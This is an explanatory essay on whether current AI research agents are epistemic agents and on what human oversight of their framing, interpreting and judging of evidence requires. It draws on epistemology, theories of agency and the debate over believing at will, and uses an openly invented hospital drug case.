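# Epistemic Agency and Human Oversight of AI: What It Requires and Whether Current Systems Have It

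## Human oversight, knowledge and the argument from epistemic agency

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system, evaluate its decisions and can intervene when necessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines it in roughly these terms in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), and warns that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve outcomes. Oversight is an issue wherever software makes or prepares decisions that matter to people, such as in benefit offices, hospitals, recruitment, weapons and, increasingly, scientific research.

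People want humans to oversee AI systems partly because machines make mistakes and someone has to answer for them. Others give a reason based on knowledge. They see AI systems as tools that carry out tasks, sometimes very well, but argue that research and judgement also involve framing questions, interpreting evidence and deciding what counts as knowledge, which require an epistemic agent. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, belief, evidence and understanding, and an epistemic agent is, roughly, someone who can direct their own beliefs and inquiry in the light of reasons. Proponents of this view argue that AI systems are not agents of this kind, so people must keep this work for themselves.

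The argument mattered little in practice while software only searched and calculated. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a study in which researchers thought aloud as they worked, describes two lines of development, one of tools that speed up what researchers already do and leave them at the centre of the work, and another of tools that do the intellectual work and leave researchers to evaluate the result. Systems at the far end of the second line, such as AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, review the literature, generate hypotheses, run experiments and write the paper without a researcher involved between those steps. A laboratory that can buy such a system has to decide which work to give it.

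### Belief, justification and knowledge

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives everyday examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it. This sense of the word doesn't imply doubt, as "I believe the shop is open" does, and outright belief is closer to being sure than to finding something likely.

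A belief can be true and still fall short of knowledge. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of William, who flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but William only guessed. Plato made the same point with a jury that a crafty lawyer talks into the right verdict. William and the jury both lack justification, which requires that a belief be a proper one to hold given what the believer has to go on.

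Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on the believer's own mental states, such as whether the belief fits the evidence the person has. Externalists hold that facts outside the person's mind can also matter. Reliabilists, the best-known externalists, count a belief as justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The disagreement matters for machines because anyone with an answer key can measure how often a process gives correct answers, but it is much less clear what a program's mental states would be.

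Having good evidence for a claim is also different from believing the claim because of that evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid ignores plenty of good evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then concludes that it is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. The evidence supports her conclusion but played no part in how she reached it.

On the traditional analysis, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Few philosophers now think these conditions are sufficient. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a counterexample around 770. Thirsty travellers see what they take to be water, walk to it, find that it was a mirage, and then discover real water under a rock at the same spot. They had good reason to believe there was water there, but their belief was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made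 such cases famous in 1963, and no repair to the analysis has won general agreement.

Most philosophers still regard all three conditions as necessary, including belief. If they are right, a system without beliefs knows nothing, however many correct answers it gives. Some, such as Colin Radford, disagree that belief is necessary. Radford imagined Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most answers right because he once learned the material and has retained it. Radford held that Albert knows when Queen Elizabeth died without believing it. Critics reply either that Albert has a belief he is unaware of or that he doesn't really know.

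### Language models, AI agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, *c* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ), the model assigns a probability *P*(*w* | *c*) to every token *w* in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text to produce these probabilities, then adjust them with further training that rewards useful or correct answers. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

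An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. As Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, a model on its own only turns input into output. To act over time, it needs at least some memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The software sends the model a prompt, carries out whatever action the model's output specifies, feeds back the result, and repeats. Engineers call this system an agent, but whether it is an *epistemic* agent is a separate question.

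The scaffold is the software around the model. It consists of standing instructions, tools, stored notes and limits on what the system may touch. Some authors use "scaffold" only for what is assembled before the model runs, and "harness" for the software that runs it. Gertler and colleagues reject that distinction because the two do not stay separate in practice, and they call the whole layer the harness. The scaffold has a large effect on what a given model can do. In one comparison they cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks with one scaffold and 12% with another. In another, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of a benchmark's hard tasks with a scaffold built for the purpose and 6.7% with a general one. A claim about what AI can or cannot do therefore needs to specify the scaffold as well as the model.

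### An invented example: the drug and the kidneys

This case and its figures are invented. A hospital team wants to know whether an old, cheap drug lowers the risk of a kidney complication that some patients develop after surgery. The hospital has records of 10,000 surgical patients, of whom 2,000 were taking the drug for another reason. The team gives an AI agent access to the records, a statistics package and a search tool for medical papers, then types a single question: "Does this drug lower the risk of the complication in our patients?"

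A few hours later the agent returns a twelve-page report. Of the patients on the drug, 6 in 100 had the complication, compared with 9 in 100 of the others. The report opens with the claim that the drug lowers the risk by a third.

The agent first had to frame the question, and it did most of this out of sight. The team's sentence left open what counts as the complication (a laboratory value above some threshold or a doctor's diagnosis), how long after surgery to look, and whom to compare the patients with. The agent had to settle each of these to run any analysis, if only by choosing one column of the database over another. It may also have been the wrong question. If the surgeons want to know whether to *start* patients on the drug the week before an operation, records of people who had taken it for years may not help them much.

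Then someone has to interpret the 6 and the 9. Perhaps the drug protects the kidneys. Perhaps doctors avoid prescribing it to people whose kidneys are already weak, so the patients on it would have done better anyway. Perhaps the hospital tests one group more often and so catches more mild cases. All three explanations fit the two numbers, and choosing between them requires knowing something about how the records were produced. As with Ingrid's black cat, the report's conclusion could be true even if the model drew it from papers absorbed in training and included the hospital's records without relying on them.

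Suppose the agent now adjusts for how healthy each patient's kidneys were beforehand, and the gap narrows but doesn't close. Does the hospital *know* that the drug helps? The team could tell the wards that it does, record a possible link and ask for a proper trial, or set the report aside. Each choice gives the finding a different status. In this argument, deciding what counts as knowledge means deciding which status the finding deserves.

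### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way to describe how closely people oversee a machine comes from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by how much a human takes part. With a human *in* the loop, the robot fires only on a person's command. With a human *on* the loop, it picks targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it picks targets and fires with no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines the terms more generally. A human in the loop is directly involved in a process, a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human out of the loop is absent.

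In the hospital, a doctor is in the loop if she must approve each conclusion before it reaches the wards. A statistician is on the loop if he follows the agent's analysis as it runs and can halt it. Everyone is out of the loop if the finding goes straight into the software that prompts doctors about prescriptions.

These labels describe people's assigned roles better than the oversight they actually exercise. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is limited enough, and a statistician with forty such logs to follow would have a similarly limited ability to supervise.

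It also matters *what* the person approves. Gertler and colleagues illustrate their account with a research agent that browses the web. The agent searches and reads automatically, but it needs the user's permission to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form, and some parts of the web are off limits. These rules are sensible for preventing damage. But the agent also draws up the search plan, compares the sources and stops when it has answered the questions. The example includes no approval step for any of these decisions, so a person could approve every upload without reviewing any of the agent's judgements.

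### The argument in numbered premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Research and judgement include framing questions, interpreting evidence and deciding what counts as knowledge.
2. Only an epistemic agent can do these things.
3. Current AI systems are not epistemic agents.
4. What a system cannot do must stay with people.

Therefore people must keep these three tasks.

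Many people already accept something close to the argument's conclusion. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills needed to do research with language models, finds that researchers remain responsible for evaluating evidence, interpreting results and justifying conclusions. The argument's premises are stated less often, and each needs a different kind of support.

**Premise 1** needs more defence than it first seems to. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and AI agents work together in science, lists framing problems, comparing evidence, interpreting uncertainty and deciding whether a result is worth pursuing among the requirements of scientific innovation. It also separates routine work inside accepted methods, such as screening papers or following a protocol, from assessing contested findings and searching for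 new directions. A defender of the premise therefore has to show how much of ordinary research involves the three tasks, and whether each is a single task. Framing the hospital's question involved a dozen small choices, several of which a senior doctor would leave to a student.

**Premise 2** needs a definition of epistemic agency and a reason why nothing less is enough. Definitions vary a good deal. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives a demanding one, the capacity to initiate, monitor, validate, coordinate and take responsibility for the processes by which one produces knowledge. The words "can do" are also ambiguous. They may mean that a system without agency would do the work badly, which can be tested by looking at results. Or they may mean that its output would not count as the real thing however good it was, just as a parrot that says "I do" does not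 get married. This second claim needs a conceptual argument, because benchmark scores are not direct evidence for or against it. A defender of the premise has to choose which claim to argue for, or establish both.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) support **Premise 3** in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that language models "are not epistemic agents but stochastic pattern-completion systems". They divide human judgement into seven stages, from sensing the world to weighing values, and argue that at each stage a language model does something different in kind from what a person does. They think search tools and external memory make a system more convincing without making it more of a knower.

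In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) instead define an epistemic AI agent by what it does. It pursues goals related to knowledge without sustained human input, and its actions shape the information that other people rely on. They leave open whether it has justified beliefs, because they think its effects are what matter for ethics and safety. The two groups could both be right, because they use the term for different things. The argument works only if "epistemic agent" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. The evidence must also be about whole systems, including the scaffold, and someone has to keep checking it because the argument is about "current" systems.

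**Premise 4** moves from what a system cannot do to what people must do. If the agent cannot interpret the hospital's figures, either a person interprets them or nobody does, and a fluent twelve-page report makes it easy to miss that nobody has. A defender has to show that this work is worth doing and that overseers can do it, and has to explain what "staying with people" means, which need not be doing everything by hand. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) locates a person's epistemic agency in understanding the limits of what they have delegated and being able to intervene effectively once a system reaches those limits.

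Arguments at this point often appeal to responsibility, which can support the conclusion without premise 3. The guidelines of COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, bar AI systems from authorship because they cannot hold ethical or legal responsibility. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports this rule and notes an awkward consequence, which is that if the AI supplied the main idea, the human who signs becomes something like its ghostwriter. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the legitimacy of delegated research depends on human guidance, completed human verification and an identifiable person who takes responsibility, regardless of who or what did the work. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) would still leave it to accountable humans to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. Someone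 who reasons this way could accept that the hospital's agent is an epistemic agent and still want a doctor to decide what to tell the wards.

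## The difference between a tool and an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the use of that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* starts from this definition and notes that almost anything qualifies if acting only means causing a change. Fire acts on a log when it burns it. The encyclopedia's entry *Action* adds that a cat stalking a bird acts in a way that fire does not, and that a tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle separates what animals do from what people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. People who disagree about whether a program is an agent may have different kinds of action in mind.

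### Intentions, goals and norms

The standard view in philosophy, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, is that agency is the capacity for intentional action. Suppose someone turns on a light and accidentally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she turned on the light intentionally. On Davidson's account, an action is intentional if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. The requirement that they cause it in the right way excludes cases like that of a climber who intends to drop the man hanging on his rope, but is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His intention caused the man to fall, but loosening his grip was not an action.

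On this view, a machine is an agent only if it has suitable mental states. Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute such states to anything whose behaviour we can predict well by doing so, which poses no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Realists require internal states that actually represent the world, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from obvious that AI systems have them.

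AI researchers often work with a more minimal view, on which an agent acts towards a goal, guided by a model of its environment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) explains that an agent needs this model because aiming at an outcome requires some way of relating actions to outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes increasingly sophisticated agents. Simple reflex agents apply fixed rules to what they sense. Model-based reflex agents add a simple internal model. Goal-based agents use their model to test possible actions against a goal. For example, a robot taxi compares routes until it finds one that gets the passenger to their destination on time.

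Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), come close to reversing this ranking. They require no mental representation of goals, but they set three other conditions. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual, it must be the active source of what it does there, and it must regulate its activity by norms of its own. They express the condition about activity in equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

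d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for some *p* in *Q*, during a period *T*

Here *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. The first two equations mean that each affects the other under a set of conditions *Q*, which is true of any two things that interact. The third means that for a while the agent changes some of those conditions itself. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls drop in almost the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to free fall.

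A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A Parkinson's tremor is not an action, because it does not follow the person's own norms. A robot does not clearly meet the conditions on individuality and norms, because an observer or designer decides where the robot ends and what counts as doing well. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) similarly concludes that ChatGPT lacks autonomous agency and describes it as a "library-that-talks".

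### Van Lier on artificial agents in science

In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (2023), the philosopher Maud van Lier recommends combining four kinds of model to make notions of agency usable for research. With the first, researchers build up an agent from simple capacities, adding only what each new task requires. With the second, they compare artificial agents with something more familiar, such as a scientist, an instrument or a corporation. With the third, they look for regularities that hold for all agents, and with the fourth, they compare what people in different fields mean by "agent".

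For the third kind of model, van Lier borrows an account from Christian List and Philip Pettit. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. Whether a system is an agent can then depend on what we count as part of it. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm designs experiments and a robot carries them out. The algorithm cannot intervene in anything by itself, but the laboratory as a whole could count as an agent.

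Van Lier also separates passive from active technology. A microscope is passive, and so is a fully automated experiment if a scientist has decided its parameters, how to run it and what to conclude. A technology is active when it can intervene and observe by itself. An active system can still be an instrument, because its user may supply the purpose of the experiment.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a stricter definition, in which an agent is something that things can be *up to*. What an agent does depends on its environment, its own history of learning and experience, and its repertoire of possible actions, which it can extend. Its actions change all three. It also forms new goals while pursuing existing ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may go on to try the stone on every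 object it finds.

They tested this model on Coscientist, a chemistry system built around GPT-4. When told to perform a particular reaction, Coscientist searched the web, read equipment manuals, wrote code and ran the experiment on laboratory hardware. But it had four fixed modules and started afresh after each experiment, so they judged it "more like a tool than an agent". Both gaps have since narrowed. According to Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated 2026), most modern AI agents have components for memory, tool use and continual adaptation. The requirement about goals remains the hardest to meet.

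### Four features under one word

These accounts disagree partly because the word "agent" covers several features that can occur separately. A system may act without step-by-step instructions, choose the means to a goal, choose the goal itself, or set the standard of success. Setting the standard is different from choosing the goal, because two researchers can both want to know whether a drug works and disagree about how much evidence would settle it.

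The table scores seven cases by what each does in its usual role.

| Case | Acts without step-by-step instruction | Chooses means | Chooses ends | Sets the standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calculator | No | No | No | No |
| DENDRAL | Yes, once started | Within fixed rules | No | No |
| Robot scientist | Mostly | Yes | Hypotheses only | No |
| AlphaFold | Yes, once started | No | No | No |
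| Current AI research agent | Yes | Yes | Mostly sub-goals | In part |
| Human assistant following orders | Yes | Yes | Mostly sub-goals | In part |

A thermostat switches the heating on unprompted, but it has one response and someone else picks the temperature. A calculator waits for each key.

DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965, used explicit rules drawn from chemists' knowledge to infer the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. It searched through many candidate structures, but the rules fixed how it searched and what counted as a good match. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) says that static expert systems, the family of rule-based programs that includes DENDRAL, are not agents.

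The robot scientist in the table is Adam, one of the cases van Lier discusses. Its builders wanted to automate the whole cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, interpreting the result and starting again. Adam picked its next experiment, but only within a narrow field, and it relied on many preprogrammed facts and frequent help from technicians.

A system can apparently be very capable without being much of an agent. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than people can, but it scores almost the same as a thermostat on agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that AlphaFold doesn't choose whether to predict protein shapes or how to learn to do so. Chai and Railton add that people don't usually count it as an agent because it takes no action beyond making predictions.

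A current research agent has far more latitude than a tool. Chai and Railton report that people still specify the goals of most AI agents, but the agents form their own sub-goals and plans. Some also generate hypotheses, usually in a field people have chosen. The score for standards is "in part" because such a system often has to set small standards itself. For example, the hospital's agent had to decide which laboratory value counted as a complication, though the team would judge whether the finding was good enough to use.

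The human assistant gets the same scores. When she is told to count the cells on two hundred slides, she organises the work and decides what to do with a smudged slide, but someone else chose the study and the acceptable error rate. She is still an agent, since she could refuse, propose a better study or object that the error rate is too high, and she has goals of her own outside work. So the table records roles, and a role can leave many of a person's capacities unused. If a tool is something people use for a task whose goal and standard they set themselves, the assistant's role is close to a tool's. Using an AI system as a tool is therefore no evidence that it lacks agency. Anyone who thinks the system differs from the assistant has to identify something she could do that it could not.

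### Autonomy without a choice of ends

In engineering, "autonomous" usually refers to the columns on the left of the table. Self-driving laboratories can run for days or weeks without human intervention, but they don't choose their own field. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, shows how independently a system can pursue a goal it didn't choose. Chai and Railton report that its developers found it played better as they removed human input, and that it came up with entirely novel moves. The rules of chess still determined what counted as winning.

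Something can also have ends without autonomy. The taxi's passenger chooses the destination but doesn't drive. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a kitten whose mother warms it. The norm is the kitten's own, since its body has to stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother is the one who acts.

Researchers have long disagreed about which of these the word should mean. Timaite and Castelle's review of the field, *Agents without Agency* (2025), contrasts two uses from the 1990s. For Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, an autonomous agent uses experience to direct its actions towards a goal, and it doesn't much matter who chose the goal. The roboticist Tim Smithers reserved the word for systems whose steering comes from within themselves. Marchal and colleagues define an epistemic AI agent by what it does without sustained human input, which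 is closer to the textbook's use.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly distinguish *self-driven* systems, which keep going without help, from *authentic* ones, which do what they do because of what they have learned and lived through as individuals. Their best artificial example is a simulated town whose inhabitants run on a language model and keep a record of their experiences. A user prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom passed the invitation on, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call these characters genuine agents inside the simulation. The researchers who built the town compared them to animated Disney characters and disclaimed any genuine agency.

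The party also shows a weakness in using new goals as a threshold. Going to a party is a new plan for the guest, but it may only serve a goal already in the character's description, such as being friendly and outgoing. Likewise, the monkey with the stone may crack open a new object as another way of looking for food. Almost any goal, whether a person's or a machine's, looks like a means once someone names a broader goal behind it. A more useful test is whether a system can drop or revise the goal it started with when it finds reason to. Chai and Railton note that humans and other natural agents modify their end goals as well as their plans.

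### Instruments that learn

Some philosophers think scientific instruments are already blurring the distinction between tool and agent. Žliobaitė's *AI in Science* starts from the traditional division of labour, in which an instrument delivers values and a scientist interprets them. A conventional instrument turns what it detects into a quantity by a fixed rule, which its makers justify physically and check against known standards. A learning instrument acquires its rule from examples, so one that measures a property from images may rely on pixel patterns that nobody has defined in physical terms.

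Some of the inference therefore moves from the scientist into such an instrument, which gives weight to some features of the data and treats others as noise before the scientist sees a number. Two instruments with the same specification may measure the same quantity differently because their makers trained them on different data. Žliobaitė concludes that learning instruments blur the boundary between instrument and agent, and that they need no intentions or understanding to do so.

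The best reply is that this describes a shift from some people to others. Somebody chose the training data, the labels and the measure of error, just as somebody chose the scale on a thermometer. A learning instrument scores about the same as AlphaFold on the four features, and a user not knowing how it works doesn't make it an agent. Žliobaitė accepts much of this and holds that scientists remain responsible for endorsing a claim.

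This reply answers only part of the argument. The makers of a thermometer can state and defend the rule it follows, but the makers of a learning instrument chose the conditions under which a rule would emerge and may be unable to say what the rule is. Parts of the inference then have no human author who could explain them, even though no artificial agent is their author either. This may make oversight harder than a clear case of agency would, because a scientist who regards the instrument as a mere tool has little reason to look for interpretation inside it.

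### Agency as something people attribute

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another when they hold each other to account. All of the accounts so far instead treat it as a property of the system. An agent in Timaite and Castelle's sense is open to praise and blame, has entitlements and obligations, and can give reasons when asked. They object to asking how much agency a model has, because they see agency as a relationship rather than a quantity. They examined six influential definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s and found that only one included any of these features. They also cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not.

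They also have a political worry, that companies can shift blame for failures onto their products if the public comes to see AI systems as agents. They suggest some questions for anyone who uses an AI agent. Would you blame it, consider it answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return? They argue that if these questions sound absurd, the system isn't yet an agent in the sense that matters.

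Barandiaran and colleagues had published a good reply sixteen years earlier, in a discussion of what makes something an individual. If a system owes its identity to an observer, the observer must already be an individual, and if another observer is needed to make it one, the explanation never ends. The same reasoning applies to agency. People must already be able to attribute things before they can attribute agency, so some agency has to exist before anyone confers it. Attributions can also be wrong. People readily see desires and intentions in animated shapes that have none.

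The regress argument shows that agency can't be only a matter of attribution. It gives little support to the claim that machines are agents, though, since Barandiaran and colleagues think that living things are the clear cases of agents that need no observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) suggests a way to keep part of the sociological point. Its conditions for agency include having a boundary, having a goal and being the source of one's own actions. Observers can apply these conditions only after choosing what to count as the system, as they do with the self-driving laboratory. Once they have chosen, whether the system adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal is a matter of fact, and they can be mistaken about it.

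Timaite and Castelle make a stronger case about accountability. A system can plan regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but whether it is answerable for the result depends on other people and on institutions that can grant or withdraw that status. They mention that California has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate.

### One line or several

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef ranks low on these dimensions, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Both have more agency than a grain of sand, but far less than a person. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that people need a threshold because people treat agents and machines differently. We rely on a machine but keep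 fail-safes in place, whereas we trust an agent to understand why something would be wrong.

That is a good reason for drawing a line somewhere, but it doesn't show that the systems themselves have a sharp boundary. Schools set pass marks on continuous scales for similar reasons. Several lines fit the cases in the table better than one. Freedom from instruction, choice of means and choice of ends all come in degrees, and current AI agents have a good deal of the first two but much less of the third. People settle accountability separately, by convention and law.

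The premise that "AI systems are tools" is therefore too imprecise to support the argument about human control. It could mean that people set the systems' goals, which is mostly true of current systems. But people also set the assistant's goals, and the assistant can certainly interpret evidence. The argument would be supported if the premise meant that AI systems cannot weigh reasons or judge whether a standard is a good one, but the difference between a tool and an agent doesn't show that this is true.

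## Whether forming a belief is something a person does

The argument for human control assumes that people control their beliefs and AI systems don't. Many philosophers doubt that people do. They think beliefs happen to us, and Kearl (2023) reports that some wonder whether we control our thinking any more than our digestion. If they are right, a machine's lack of control over its beliefs would not distinguish it from the person supervising it.

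Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, rejects these doubts but sets out clearly the form they share:

1. Anything that is an exercise of agency has a certain feature.
2. Belief lacks that feature.
3. So belief is not an exercise of agency.
4. People are responsible only for exercises of their agency, so they are not responsible for what they believe.

Sceptics disagree about which feature required for agency is missing from belief. Some say we cannot believe at will, others that only truth can settle what we believe, and others that belief is a state and not an action. Each has to show both that belief lacks the feature and that agency requires it.

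### Believing at will

In a 1988 argument, William Alston asked readers to try to start believing, immediately and just by deciding to, that the United States is still a British colony. He was confident that nobody could do it, even for $500,000,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) ("doxastic" means relating to belief) describes four kinds of control that Alston considered. The first is basic control, such as picturing a pink elephant simply by deciding to. The second also takes a single act but depends on other things working, as turning on a light depends on the wiring. The third is long-range control, such as getting fit for a marathon over several months. The weakest is indirect influence, as when someone spends time with relatives who vote differently and her own political views gradually change. Alston thought that we have only this last kind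 of control over our beliefs. You can form a belief about the first word on page 3 of a book by opening it, but you can't choose which word you will find there.

The colony example is easy for Alston because all the evidence points one way. Carl Ginet describes a driver, fifty miles into a trip, who can't quite remember locking her front door and decides to believe that she did. Alston replies that in cases like this, she may not have formed a belief at all. She may only have accepted the claim as a basis for action and kept driving, which she could do while still unsure. Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, had already reported from his own experience that when a question is open, we can't assent to one side just by willing it.

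Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that believing at will is impossible in principle. If I could do it, I could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and I would know I had this power. I could then hold a belief that I also regarded as false. But to believe something is to take it to be true, so there can be no such power.

*Deciding to Believe Redux*, which defends a related conclusion, concedes that most philosophers consider Williams's argument a failure. Barbara Winters objected that someone might have the power to believe at will without knowing it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who can sometimes will themselves to believe something when the evidence is inconclusive, then immediately forget how they came to believe it. They never catch themselves believing something they think is false. Winters still accepted the more modest claim that nobody can think "I believe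 this, and my believing it has no connection with whether it is true."

Nishi Shah and David Velleman's work on deliberation also connects belief with truth. When a doctor asks herself whether to believe that a drug works, she finds that she is asking whether it works. A bribe may give her a good reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the drug works. This explains why Alston's $500,000,000 fails to produce a belief. It may still leave room for agency, since someone adding up a restaurant bill does the adding even though she has no say over the correct total.

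### Belief as a state

A sceptic can accept that adding up numbers is an action but deny that believing the total is one. Shah and Velleman say that belief is a state, and on this view believing is more like being tall than like running. In *Epistemic Agency*, Setiya (2013) develops this point into a general challenge to the view that we are active in inferring, judging or believing.

Setiya grants that forming a belief and losing confidence in one are changes, and that we can bring them about by gathering evidence, asking other people, running through arguments or hiring a hypnotist. Setiya also grants that we believe things for reasons, but holds that believing one thing on the ground of another is itself a state. Someone who believes that the bank is closed because it is Sunday goes on believing it for that reason while she is asleep. For Setiya, epistemic agency amounts to believing for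 reasons and changing our beliefs over time, with no further activity involved.

Matthew Boyle thinks this leaves out our relation to our own beliefs. He argues that if beliefs were only stored states, we would be responsible for them as we are for a bicycle that we chose to acquire and have to maintain. But when someone's grounds for a belief are poor, we criticise *her*, and we expect her to be able to say why she holds it. Boyle concludes that believing is a continuing act of holding something true.

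One can keep Boyle's point about responsibility without calling belief an activity. *Belief as an act of reason* distinguishes two meanings of "act of reason". It may mean a rational activity, which takes place over time, or any exercise of a rational capacity, which could be static. Belief could be an act of reason in the static sense only. Jacobs, in *Husserl on Epistemic Agency*, also accepts that beliefs are states, but finds activity in attentive judgement, when a person is aware of the evidence and lets it count. Setiya could fairly ask what calling this "active" adds to saying that the person believes for reasons. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether we are responsible for a belief itself or only for how we manage it.

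### Reflection as one more process

Even if most beliefs simply arise in us, we seem able to take charge by stopping to check them. Kornblith (2019), in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, argues that we greatly overrate this ability.

He begins with Laurence BonJour's view that we have a duty to reflect critically on our beliefs, and that a belief held without reflection is unjustified. Suppose I reflect on my belief that the president is in New York and conclude that my evidence is good. That conclusion is a new belief, and I haven't reflected on it. If I do, I get a third belief, and so on. Reflection has to stop somewhere, and on BonJour's view everything then rests on an unjustified belief.

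Kornblith's other evidence comes from psychology. We can bring only a few considerations to mind at once, and those that support what we already think come more easily, so checking a belief tends to make us more confident without making us more accurate. In experiments on choice blindness, people stated a preference, such as strawberry jam over grape, and the experimenters then asked some of them why they had chosen grape. Very few noticed the switch. The others sincerely defended the choice they hadn't made, in as much detail as people explaining their real choices. Kornblith concludes that we reconstruct our reasoning rather than observe it, and that because we assume it was rational, our account is least accurate when we have reasoned badly.

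He now goes further and argues that belief change is nothing like the arguments we seem to run through in our heads. He cites Christopher Cherniak's calculation that, on certain assumptions, checking a few hundred sentences for consistency would take until the heat death of the universe. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because it counts only against the idea that a mind checks everything it believes against everything else. A person who compares a new claim with three or four relevant ones doesn't face this problem.

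In *Reflection On*, Smithies defends reflection by pointing out that it can be done well. In a classic experiment, people choosing between identical pairs of socks favoured the pair on the right and invented differences in colour or texture to explain why. They could not have discovered this bias by reflecting, but they could have realised that they had no reason to think the pairs differed. Reflection clearly helped in other experiments, where people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to state a reason for each move. Smithies also avoids the regress by requiring only that a justified belief *could* survive ideal reflection, whether or not anyone reflects on it.

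Kornblith argues persuasively that reflection is a causal process like any other and that it often goes wrong in the same way as the thinking it is meant to correct. But reflecting can still be something we do, just as walking is something we do even though it is a causal process and people sometimes trip.

### Blame, and the difference between sitting and being tall

Simion argues that believing must be an exercise of agency because we are plainly responsible for our beliefs. This reverses the sceptics' argument, which starts from the premise that believing isn't an exercise of agency and concludes that we aren't responsible for our beliefs. She thinks the evidence for responsibility is overwhelming, since people constantly criticise one another's beliefs, and those criticised usually defend themselves with reasons instead of protesting that they couldn't help it.

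Alston's indirect influence offers another explanation of this practice. Rik Peels accepts that we lack direct control over belief, but holds that we are responsible for beliefs because we control things that influence them. We might blame a man for a foolish opinion because he only reads one newspaper. Simion similarly holds that a sexist who cannot believe what women tell him is responsible for his belief. The belief is not an exercise of his capacity to respond to evidence, but the bias that blocks this capacity is his own fault. If that is right, a person can be responsible for a belief that is not itself an exercise of agency. Simion's argument from blame then establishes only that agency was involved at some point in the history of the belief, which Alston would not deny.

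Her reply to the claim that belief is a state is much better. Sitting in a chair, holding a glass of wine and wearing a hat are all states, but they involve our agency in a way that being tall doesn't. She calls them *agentive states*. Whether a state is agentive depends on its continuing character, not on how it began. A tan results from sunbathing but persists without our help, while someone who fell into a chair may now be exercising agency by sitting in it. So the sceptic needs a further argument to get from "belief is a state" to "belief doesn't involve agency".

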